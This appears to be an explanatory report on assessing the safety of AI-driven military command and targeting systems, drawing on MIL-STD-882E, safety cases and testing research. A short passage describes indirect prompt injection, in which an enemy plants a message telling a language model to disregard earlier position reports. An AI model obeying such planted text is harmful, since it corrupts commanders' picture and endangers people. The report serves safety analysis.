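# Assessing the Safety of AI-Driven Military Command Systems

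## What is an AI-driven command system, and what does it mean for one to be safe?

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, together with the people, equipment and procedures that support it. A C2 system can be a tent with a paper map, radios and a staff, or a computer network that shows the same map to thousands of users. In an AI-driven command system, software that has learned from data shapes what commanders see, which options they receive or what they order. Armed forces already use such systems in combat. It is less clear whether anyone can show that they are safe, because the safety engineering methods that militaries apply to new equipment were developed for machines whose designers could state in advance what each part would do.

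The definition covers two easily confused activities. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control changes those conditions as events unfold. For example, a general commands by ordering a brigade to hold a river crossing until Thursday, and staff officers exercise control when they move an artillery battery on Tuesday because a bridge has collapsed. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* because the doctrinal definition doesn't specify who performs either activity, so an assessor can record that a program has taken over some piece of control from a staff officer without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

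### Where learned software enters

Richard and colleagues work through several invented cases. In one, a naval task group relies on software to maintain its shared picture, a map of unit positions that should be the same on every ship. The software merges radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports, and chooses for itself which platform to query next to fill a gap. In another, a planning system receives a campaign objective, assigns questions about supply, strikes and intelligence collection to separate subordinate programs, and combines their answers into alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. In a third, a force-allocation system tracks which units are worn down, redeployed or free, and proposes new tasks for them without waiting for a request.

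Target nomination is the step at which someone puts an object or a person forward as a candidate for attack. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) describes a tool for this step called Lavender, which the Israel Defence Forces have used since 2023 to identify targets in Gaza with minimal human oversight. Lavender drew on publicly acquired data that people had labelled in civilian settings.

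Each of these jobs can look like clerical help but may shift authority. Richard and colleagues use a framework from the command theorists David Alberts and Richard Hayes, which describes any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Software that picks its own sources acquires a decision right, because the choice of sources determines what information the commander has to reason with. Often no one in the organisation has decided to give the software that right.

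### A hypothetical headquarters system

Suppose an army division's headquarters runs an AI-driven command system, which we will call the headquarters system. Drone video, radar tracks, intercepted radio signals and typed reports from units flow into a fusion program, which classifies objects, merges reports that seem to concern the same object and places the result on a shared map with a confidence score. A ranking program, trained on the past choices of targeting analysts, orders the objects by apparent military value and urgency. A fixed rule then removes every object within a set distance of a place on the no-strike list, such as a hospital. A planning program built on a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text) uses the remaining objects to draft a plan that specifies which unit attacks which target, with what, when, and where the drones look next. An officer sees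 the map, the ten highest-ranked targets and the plan on one screen, and approves, alters or rejects the plan. Orders then go out to the units. The system stores the officer's choices, and every few weeks the contractor retrains the ranking program on them.

Assaad and Williams imagine a similar chain for the higher-level decision of whether a state should resort to force at all. One set of models monitors sensors for departures from peacetime patterns, another flags oddities in intelligence and press reports, and a third suggests strategies.

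The headquarters system is a decision-support system, which means it gives information and recommendations to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Much of the public argument about military AI concerns such weapons, but decision-support software can also shape decisions, even though it is often defended as only advising. If the fusion program finds four hundred objects and the officer's screen shows ten, the software has filtered out the other 390 before anyone looks. Assaad and Williams are concerned less with a leader who declares war because a machine recommended it than with the subtle influence such systems have on the people around a decision, which is harder to trace.

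The no-strike rule and the ranking program also differ in how they were made, and this difference matters more for safety than the one between advice and weapons. A programmer wrote the rule, and anyone who can read the code can work out what it will do for any pair of coordinates. Nobody wrote the ranking, because engineers chose a mathematical model with a very large number of adjustable values, fed it past cases, and let an automatic procedure change the values until a measure of error, the loss function, became small. In supervised learning, people label the cases and the model learns to reproduce the labels. In unsupervised learning, the model finds patterns in unlabelled data, and in reinforcement learning, a reward signal guides it. Large language models first learn from text, where the order of the words serves as the label, and engineers then adapt them to a particular job with far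 less data.

The output in every case is a statistical prediction, but it still contains hidden human judgement. Someone had to label each vehicle in the training video as military or civilian, and Assaad and Williams point out that labellers may have to force highly contestable cases into discrete categories. A pickup truck driven by an armed man, for example, could be given either label.

### What armed forces are fielding

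The clearest case of such software in wide use is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). By March 2026 every US combatant command was using it, and Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had decided to make it a program of record, a status that brings stable funding (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). A senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s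 everything app*).

Officials also credit Maven with a very high pace of attack in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Terrill relays their statement that the military used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about twenty an hour. Harper gives a later figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days. These are the department's own numbers, and they measure output, not how many of the targets were found by machine learning or how many were what the analysts thought they were. Some of Maven's functions also don't depend on machine learning. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* mentions object detection in drone video, which uses machine learning, but the Marines also use Maven to file routine situation reports, which doesn't require it.

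The US Army is buying its own system, Next Generation Command and Control. The company Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for it on 5 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA. An Army exercise earlier that year closely resembled the hypothetical headquarters. A special operations unit identified a target and passed it digitally to Army systems, Anduril's Lattice software generated response options, and a commander reviewed them. This account, from ASDNews (2026), reads like the manufacturer's own, so it is better evidence of the software's intended use than of its performance.

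Agent Network goes a step further by using AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced the system on 25 June 2026, as MeriTalk reported. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are key contractors, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

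On 13 November 2026 the office in charge, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, became the Super Intelligence Office. Its existing programs continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. No test results for Agent Network appear to be public, but this proves little about whether testing has taken place, since much of it would be classified. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the office to share more information, as its predecessor did. An intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

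### Complex systems, hazards and risk

Systems like these are complex in the engineer's sense: they have many parts that interact in many ways, and nobody can work out how the whole will behave by studying each part separately. Behaviour is emergent when it arises only from the arrangement of the parts. In the headquarters system, for example, the planning program may send drones to watch the area with the most highly ranked objects. More video from that area yields more detections there, the detections raise the area's ranking, and the next plan sends more drones. The division can then lose sight of its other flank even though every program is behaving as it did in its own tests.

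An AI-driven command system includes people as well as software. Assaad and Williams treat the software, the decision maker and the surrounding organisation as one socio-technical system. Richard and colleagues likewise place the model inside an agent, which adds memory and tools, and the agent inside a deployed system that includes the operators and their organisation. A model's good test score therefore describes only the innermost layer. Evidence about the whole deployed system is much harder to get, and Assaad and Williams warn that a realistic test may not be possible until someone has made a real decision and the consequences have followed.

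The unwatched flank is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some external conditions. Here, harm depends on whether the flank faces an enemy battalion, a column of refugees, or nothing. Risk combines the severity of that harm and its likelihood. In US military safety standards, a mishap is an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. These terms apply even if no component has failed.

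### What "safe" means

Safety engineers have traditionally tried to minimize harm over a system's whole life by identifying possible harms and guarding against them before the system goes into operation. Assaad and Williams adopt the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's wider definition of safety as "the freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes". They are writing about the decision to go to war, and they choose an inclusive definition partly because their case is hypothetical, but it also suits command during a war. It includes outcomes that no accident report would list, such as an escalation that neither side wanted.

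Safety in this sense differs from reliability, which is the likelihood that a system performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. A target-ranking program that consistently puts every ambulance near the front line in its top ten could be perfectly reliable but unsafe. A program that crashes every hour is unreliable, but it may do little harm if the staff switch to a paper map each time.

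Security is protection against people who mean to interfere, and Richard and colleagues list it separately from safety as a dimension of testing. Safety and security overlap in war more than in most fields. An enemy who slips false reports into the fusion program, for example, both breaches its security and creates a hazard. But hazards can also arise without an enemy's interference, as with the drones that drift towards one flank.

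Safety also differs from lawfulness. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks directed at civilians, but it allows incidental harm to them that is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A lawful strike can therefore kill civilians whose deaths assessors might want to count in judging safety. Shelling one's own troops by mistake is a grave safety failure but does not usually breach that law.

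Leveson's broad definition leaves much to whoever applies it. Assaad and Williams ask who or what decides that something is harmful or undesirable, and how the answer changes with time and circumstance. The question is more pressing for a command system than for a power station because some of the harm is intended. A leader may have to choose, as they put it, which aspects of safety to support and which harms to impose. Unless someone with authority writes down which outcomes count, people can use "safe" to mean whatever suits them, and no test could prove them wrong. A narrow definition is easier to test against but would miss the escalation, and quite possibly the unwatched flank. It seems better to start from the broad definition and then state, for one system and one use, which outcomes count and who chose them.

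### Claim, evidence, argument

An assurance case is a structured justification for accepting a system for a stated use. When it concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. Richard and colleagues divide it into a claim about what must hold, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that connects the two. For the headquarters system, one claim might be that in a named region, with named sensors, a medical vehicle appears among the top ten targets no more than once in a thousand screens. The evidence could be an exercise in which the program ranked vehicles whose identity the testers knew. The argument would then need to include reasons to think the exercise resembles the war. It would have to address whether the weather and civilian traffic are alike, and whether the ranking program is still the same one that was tested, now that the contractor has retrained it twice.

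A safety case needs a claim, which gives the data a purpose, and evidence, which gives a basis for confidence in the claim. Richard and colleagues worry most about a case that has both but whose argument nobody has examined, because such a case looks complete. They also distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria, and both from the decision to field the system. An authority outside the test organisation usually makes that decision, weighing the evaluation against operational need, cost and schedule.

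Under this scheme, the "rigorous testing" promised for Agent Network would supply evidence. The department says the purpose is for Agent Network to strengthen mission performance while upholding US legal and ethical obligations, and it lists reducing "collateral risk" among its priorities. These statements are the beginnings of claims, but the announcement does not specify the conditions of use or the level of harm that would count as failure. Internal documents may well specify both. Even if the department ran every test it has promised, outsiders could not tell from the public wording alone which results would count against fielding the system.

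## How is the safety of a conventional complex system assessed?

For US military equipment, the usual starting point is MIL-STD-882, a standard for finding hazards, reducing them and deciding who may accept the remaining risk. The current edition is revision E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which was amended in 2023, mainly to address civilian harm. It covers hardware and software from design to disposal. Its definition of a system includes personnel and data, so both the officer and the screen in the hypothetical headquarters are part of the system. A contractor has to follow the standard only if the contract invokes it.

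### From hazard to signature

A program office first writes down how it will manage hazards and sets up a database to track each one through the system's life. Engineers then search for hazards in the hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people) and intended use, drawing on mishap records and experience with similar systems. For the headquarters system, one hazard might be that the shared map shows a friendly vehicle as hostile, and the possible mishap is that artillery kills the crew.

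The next step is to rate the severity of each potential mishap. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal means a lost work day or a loss of at least $100,000, and Negligible means anything less. Because a single death is enough for the highest category, a mistaken strike on one vehicle and one on a whole battalion receive the same rating.

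Engineers also rate how likely the mishap is, using levels defined in words. The example numbers in brackets below come from an optional appendix. Severity and probability together determine the level of risk.

| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
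| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard there.

A hazard's probability depends on the unit it is measured against. The standard allows flight hours, missile firings, years of service or the life of one item, and a program must document its choice. For a command system, this choice can change the assessed risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in 10,000 is a friendly vehicle. Measured per target, the hazard is Remote and the risk Serious. Harper reported 13,000 targets for the 38 days of the campaign against Iran. At the same rate, that many targets would give an average of 1.3 such mishaps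 and a 73% chance of at least one. Measured per campaign, the same system's hazard is therefore Frequent and its risk High.

The program office then looks for ways to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference. The first choice is to eliminate the hazard through design. The next is to change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe, followed by engineered safeguards, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. In the headquarters, an engineered safeguard could be an interlock that blocks any fire mission within 500 metres of a friendly transponder, and a warning device could be a flashing symbol on the map. Teaching officers to double-check belongs in the last group, which programs should avoid relying on alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards.

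Once engineers have verified that the measures work, an official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk. Under long-standing US acquisition policy, a service's top acquisition executive accepts High risks, a program executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the users must also formally concur. Revision D called the remaining risk "residual mishap risk". According to slides published by the National Defense Industrial Association, that term was removed because of a 2007 policy change, which requires officials to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, including during tests. If later experience reveals a new hazard or a higher risk, an official must formally accept the risk again.

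The standard defines acceptable risk as the risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The procedure therefore records who knew about each risk and who accepted it, but it sets no limit on the level of harm an official may accept.

### A separate route for software

Probabilities like these are hard to obtain for software. If a type of valve has stuck nine times in ten thousand openings, engineers can estimate its failure rate. Software doesn't wear out, and developers usually write it for one application, so engineers can learn little from past failures elsewhere. The standard describes estimating the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" and uses the software's degree of control instead of probability.

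Engineers place each safety-significant function in one of five software control categories. They combine the category with the severity of the possible mishap to get a software criticality index, which sets the level of rigor, the minimum analysis and testing required. The table gives the results for functions that could contribute to a death.

| Software control category | Role of the software | Index | Minimum work |
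|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of a planned intervention before harm occurs | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | The same |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions; redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
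| 4, Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | 5 | None |

A low index means that the software deserves more scrutiny, but the index does not measure risk. A program may do all the required work and still find that the software is dangerous.

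### Classifying the headquarters system

In the example of the friendly vehicle that the map shows as hostile, the severity is Catastrophic because the crew could die. If the planning program sent its orders straight to automated guns and nobody could intervene, the program would be in category 1, with an index of 1, and the contractor would have to analyse everything down to the code.

In the headquarters described, though, an officer approves each plan, so the program office can argue that the software merely informs a decision, which puts it in category 4 with an index of 3. The contractor then no longer has to analyse the design or the code for safety. The software is the same in both cases, and the requirements differ only because of the credit given to the officer.

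A strict assessor could reject that argument based on the standard's wording. Category 4 applies where no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap, but here the officer has to notice the error and take the vehicle off the list. The category also covers "safety-related" information, which the standard uses only for Marginal and Negligible harm, even though its matrix has an entry for category 4 and Catastrophic. Category 3 would require redundant and independent safeguards, but the officer is looking at the same map that contains the error, and the no-strike rule protects hospitals, not friendly vehicles. Category 2 is the closest remaining fit, and its index is 1, the same as if there were no officer. This seems the better reading, but managers of a program under time pressure have an obvious reason to prefer category 4.

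The choice also affects what happens if the contractor skips the work. At index 1, the program must record the gap as a High risk. At index 3, it is a Medium risk, for which the standard doesn't require the users' formal concurrence. The classification can therefore determine both how thorough the safety work is and how senior the person is who accepts the risk of skipping it.

The optional appendix on software also gives credit for human action. If a software defect leaves no independent interlock between the system and a catastrophic mishap, the suggested risk is High. One remaining "interlock or human action" makes it Serious, two make it Medium and three make it Low. An officer's click therefore counts as much as a physical lock, provided the click is independent. This is hard to reconcile with the order of preference for safety measures, which puts procedures and training last.

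### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

Engineers have several techniques for filling in the tracking system. Fault-tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The tree joins causes with logic gates. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

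Here is a small fault tree with invented numbers. The top event, shells hitting a friendly vehicle, happens if the map shows the vehicle as hostile AND the officer approves the attack. The map is wrong if the vehicle's transponder has failed (probability 0.001) OR a clerk has typed in the wrong position (0.002), for a total of about 0.003. In past exercises, officers who could compare the map with a separate radio report missed one in ten such errors. The probability of the top event is then 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003, which is Remote, and the risk is Serious.

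Without the radio report, the officer has nothing to compare the map with and lets nine errors in ten through. The result is 0.003 × 0.9 = 0.0027, which is Occasional, and the risk becomes High. The tree looks the same in both cases, but its arithmetic depends on the assumption that the officer's check is independent of the thing it checks. When the two share a weakness, engineers call it a common cause.

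Failure modes and effects analysis, which the US military codified in 1949, works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the components and ask how each could fail, what the consequences would be, and whether anyone would notice. For example, a transponder can stop transmitting, so the friendly symbol disappears and the staff may start asking questions. It can also keep sending an old position. The map then shows a friendly vehicle in an empty field and an unidentified one where the crew is, and nothing on the screen looks broken. The second failure is worse, and an engineer who asked only whether the transponder works would miss it.

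Fault trees and failure-mode analysis cover only the failures that the analyst thinks of. Failure-mode analysis also usually examines components one at a time, so it handles combinations of failures poorly. Within those limits, both techniques work well for equipment whose parts have known functions and measurable failure rates.

### The British safety case

Britain's Ministry of Defence relies more on argument. Its Defence Standard 00-056 requires contractors to deliver a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The standard sets goals and leaves most of the choice of methods to contractors, who may well use fault trees and failure-mode tables as evidence. In British practice, those responsible must also reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction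 would cost grossly more than it is worth.

For the headquarters system, a US program office could meet its obligations with a list of hazards, each one rated, treated and formally accepted. A British contractor would also have to argue that the list is complete enough and that the conclusions hold where the division will fight. Having to make that argument makes gaps easier to find, provided someone checks for them.

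On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it had failed to expose the danger when it should have, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway and treated the document as paperwork. A contractor who must prove that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and the format of a safety case can't correct for that.

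### Accidents without a broken part

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow questioned whether any such method could be enough. His book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, classifies technologies by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly or too rigidly for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that when both are high, small failures will eventually combine into a disaster, however careful people are. He called such accidents "normal" because they are a property of the system, not because they are common. Extra safety devices help less than one would hope because they add parts and interactions of their own. He thought society should give up nuclear weapons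 and nuclear power.

Nancy Leveson, whose definition of safety Assaad and Williams adopted, treats accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes a hierarchy in which managers, operators and software each keep the level below them within safe limits, using a model of that level's current state. An accident happens when a limit is missing, nobody enforces it, or a controller's model no longer matches reality, even if every component is working as specified. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) lists the consequences for AI, including that engineers must find and eliminate hazards at the level of the whole system. Leveson's theory has its own method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis.

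Leveson and Perrow agree that counting component failures misses much of what makes a system unsafe, but they disagree about what engineers can do about it. Leveson and her colleagues object that complexity and coupling are largely design choices, and that Perrow confuses unreliable systems with unsafe ones. Perrow's position is also hard to refute, because a decade without an accident doesn't rule out a later one. But his warning about added safeguards applies to any proposal to make a command system safe by adding software.

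A false alarm at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, is a good test of both views. Displays at its headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack for about six minutes on 9 November 1979. Interceptors took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard. Duty officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, found no missiles and stood the forces down. According to the official explanation, simulated attack data intended for exercises and tests had entered the live warning system.

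None of the software used machine learning. As far as the public account shows, the computers correctly processed and displayed the data they received. A component-by-component failure analysis would probably have found nothing to fix. A fault tree for "the screens show an attack that isn't happening" would have helped only if someone had added a branch for exercise data. An engineer who applied revision E thoroughly might have added one, since the standard requires programs to examine interfaces as well as components.

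In Perrow's terms, exercises and real warning shared equipment in a way operators couldn't see, and a missile's flight time left them only minutes. In Leveson's terms, the system lacked a constraint that simulated data must never reach a live display. NORAD's remedy, a separate testing facility, fits her account. In June 1980, however, a failed chip in a communications device caused new false alarms by putting digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Leveson's approach can identify what designers should change, but the second round of alarms is a reason to share Perrow's doubt that such a list of changes is ever complete.

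The officers in 1979 could also consult sensors that didn't depend on the faulty picture. In the hypothetical headquarters, the fusion program has already merged the sensor reports by the time the officer sees the map. To make an equivalent check, the officer would need separate access to the raw data and enough time to use it.

### What the standard says about AI

Revision E contains no guidance on AI or machine learning, as Green, a Navy specialist speaking for himself, pointed out in 2023. Its "Autonomous" category depends on how much the software controls, not on whether its behavior was programmed or learned, so a hand-written rule and a trained ranking program with the same role fall into the same category and require the same analysis.

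The Air Force, which maintains the standard, has known about the gap since at least January 2021, when it drafted a revision F. The cover letter, which Green quotes, explains that software hazard analysis had long assumed software to be deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input, and calls revision E "woefully lacking" on machine learning. The draft brought AI into the software process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its central piece, a criticality index for AI to match the one for software, was unfinished.

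That draft didn't become the new standard. The department instead set up a working group in 2021 to consider whether a non-government standard could replace MIL-STD-882. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation and rejected it. Meanwhile, the department published Change 1 to revision E on 27 September 2023. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and made civilian harm mitigation an example of the requirements a program should identify, but the changes Hales lists don't affect the risk matrix or the software categories, or address AI.

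DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 a technical team had found 62 gaps in revision E. The Air Force would publish a revision F only if the working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. It would then decide on the next increment, a revision G. There is no public sign that revision F has been published. In September 2026, the document history in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996), a catalogue entry for an older edition, still ended with Change 1. A safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May also cites revision E. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* calls it "imperative" to develop the discipline further because of autonomy and AI.

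In the meantime, engineers have been writing supplementary guidance. Green describes fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI proposed by Bruce Nagy, a Navy researcher. The tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing, and each consists of questions that developers must answer about the AI function. How many tasks apply depends on how much confidence the program needs. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) presents an Army scheme that sorts aviation software by technique, separating hand-built expert systems from machine learning, and by its role alongside people. Under such a scheme, the no-strike rule and the ranking program would no longer get the same label. According to the same presentation, detailed guidance is lacking. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition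 university, lists a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems.

The UK MoD's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* explicitly covers reinforcement learning for command and control, as well as decision-support tools that develop courses of action or allocate tasks. It would apply to the planning program in the hypothetical headquarters even though an officer approves every plan.

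## Which assumptions of safety assessment does learned behaviour break?

Engineers verify conventional software by comparing what it does with its specification, and validate it by checking whether the specification captures what users need. Both steps require an explicit specification, which can list the correct output for each input or set out the rules the program must follow. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that a trained model has no explicit specification, only one implied by its developers' choice of data set and training objective. They therefore question what engineers can verify or validate the model against.

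Suppose the no-strike rule in the hypothetical headquarters removes every object within 500 metres of a listed hospital. A tester can place objects at 499, 500 and 501 metres and knows the correct result for each. But no document specifies how high the ranking program should rank a fuel truck beside a bridge. The tester can compare its ranking with the choices targeting analysts made in similar cases, if there are any, but this measures how well the program imitates the analysts, including their mistakes, and not whether the ranking is safe.

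This also weakens code analysis, the most demanding analysis in MIL-STD-882E. The code that runs a trained model is mostly arithmetic, and it is the same whether the model has learned to rank ambulances first or last. Learned behaviour also changes how faults are repaired. If the no-strike rule misreads one map grid, a programmer can correct the faulty line. Kroll and Berzins note that engineers can't fix a probabilistic model's failures one by one and have to work with its overall rate of correct output. If the ranking program puts an ambulance first, the contractor can retrain it on more ambulances, but the retraining may also change how it ranks everything else.

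A model that sorts objects into fixed categories will sometimes be given objects that fit none of them. If an enemy fields a new vehicle, an image-recognition system can't identify it or even flag it as new. Designers can add a "none of the above" category, but it is hard to establish how well it works for objects nobody has seen yet.

Written rules can also be wrong. For example, 500 metres may be too short for a large bomb. Kroll and Berzins find that systems built on explicit modelling choices are easier to verify than systems built on data, but that those choices can hide assumptions about the world, whereas it is easier to question how data were measured. Engineers can combine the two approaches by setting bounds and showing that any learned behaviour within them is safe. The no-strike rule sets such a bound on the ranking program, but it works only if the list includes every hospital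 and the coordinates are right.

### Three kinds of complexity

For Assaad and Williams, the problem is that complexity makes harms harder to predict. They distinguish three kinds of complexity, which they illustrate with their imagined system that advises a government on whether to go to war.

Interactive and nonlinear complexity comes from parts that depend on one another, so that one error sets off others and the cause is hard to trace. In one example, a model predicts an adversary's movements from civilian data gathered in peacetime. The adversary behaves differently in a crisis, so the model gets the positions of the adversary's forces wrong. Another model then builds a strategy on those false positions. Leaders may see a persuasive plan with no sign that its errors began with the training data.

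Because the software is complex, its outputs are probabilistic and people can't readily see how it produced them. If the system issues a surprising warning, its users may be unable to tell whether the warning is an error or a sign of a real but rare event. Assaad and Williams add that this unpredictability stays within the machine's purpose and capabilities. That limit is more reassuring for the ranking program, which can't fire a gun, than for a program that can reassign any unit in the division, which could strip a flank of its defenders without exceeding its capabilities.

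Dynamic complexity comes from speed and scale. AI changes faster than the rules that govern it, and the data it uses vary in age. If a program merges a radar track that is seconds old with an intercepted message that waited hours for a translator, it can show a situation that never existed at any one time.

Only software complexity is specific to learned behaviour. Perrow described interactive complexity in 1984, and staff officers with a paper map can also mix old reports with new ones. Trained models make both problems worse because they can combine errors inside a calculation nobody can inspect. The argument is conceptual, though, and Assaad and Williams don't measure how much worse the problems become.

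They make four recommendations. Trained experts should conduct a formal safety review. This may end in a decision not to proceed, but otherwise it should name the events that would trigger a new review. The review should cover security, trust and liability as well as technical faults. Organisations should document which tasks the software does and which people do, and train those people. States should also consider an independent regulator, perhaps modelled on nuclear regulation. These recommendations specify who should review a system and when, but not what reviewers should accept as evidence.

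### What existing tests take for granted

To address that question, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from US, UK and NATO military organisations, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document described what it examines, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, keeping only assumptions that the description stated or directly implied. This left eight assumptions, which they compared with seven properties of agentic systems.

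Suppose the planning program at the headquarters were agentic. The seven properties might then look like this:

| Property | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Keeps information across sessions and shifts | Plans around a bridge it recorded as destroyed last week |
| Objective flexibility | Changes priorities without an instruction | Shifts its effort from holding a crossing to finding enemy artillery |
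| Expanding integration | Connects to more platforms and tools after approval | Starts to use the video feed of a newly attached drone unit |
| Open-ended action space | Constructs new actions to reach a goal | Proposes that engineers defend a road as infantry |
| Proactive information seeking | Selects its own sources | Requests video of one road and not another |
| Accumulated non-determinism | Lets small early variations alter later steps | Produces two different plans from the same order |
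| Multi-agent coordination and delegation | Gives parts of the task to other programs | Receives a supply estimate as a paragraph of ordinary prose |

These properties also make such a system useful, so a designer can't simply remove them. Seven of the eight assumptions concern the system itself, and the eighth is that a human operator can supervise it.

### Describing the system in advance

Testers have never been able to try every case, so they divide the possible cases into classes in which they expect the same kind of behaviour and test a few from each. This requires **bounded behaviour**, a range of possible behaviour that testers can describe well enough for a sample to represent it. With an agentic system, testers have to judge a trajectory, the whole sequence of queries, tool calls and intermediate results. Even ten possible actions at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences.

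In an example from Richard and colleagues, a force-allocation system proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes removing the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a single unit, so a tester could put them in the same class and sample only the harmless one. Checking only the final results isn't enough either, because the system can take an unsafe step on the way to an acceptable plan.

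Testers also assume **known inputs**, because they need to know what went into the system to explain a result. Richard and colleagues' naval system chooses some of its own inputs. Suppose testers jam its radar to see how much the shared map deteriorates, and the system responds by querying submarines instead. The jamming has changed both the conditions and the inputs, and the testers can't easily tell which change made the map worse.

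A language model can also treat text it reads as an instruction. An enemy could plant a message containing an order to disregard earlier position reports. The message would pass any format check, and the model might follow the order. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Third, safety assessment requires a **fixed set of connections**, because testers approve a system together with a list of the databases, platforms and tools it can reach. Richard and colleagues imagine an ally's system joining a coalition network during an operation, with the ally bringing its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. The approved list is immediately out of date, and so is the record of which nation is responsible for which part of the system.

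### Relying on yesterday's result

**Repeatability** is the assumption that each trial is an independent sample from a stable process. Repeated trials are most informative when it holds. Large language models already weaken this assumption, since their answers can vary even under settings that users expect to remove randomness. In an agentic system the variation builds up, because each step's output becomes the next step's input. For example, if each of 30 steps had an independent 2% chance of taking a different turn, about 45% of runs would depart from the usual path. Real steps depend on one another, so the true figure is harder to calculate. Each trial also begins with whatever the last one left in memory, unless testers reset it.

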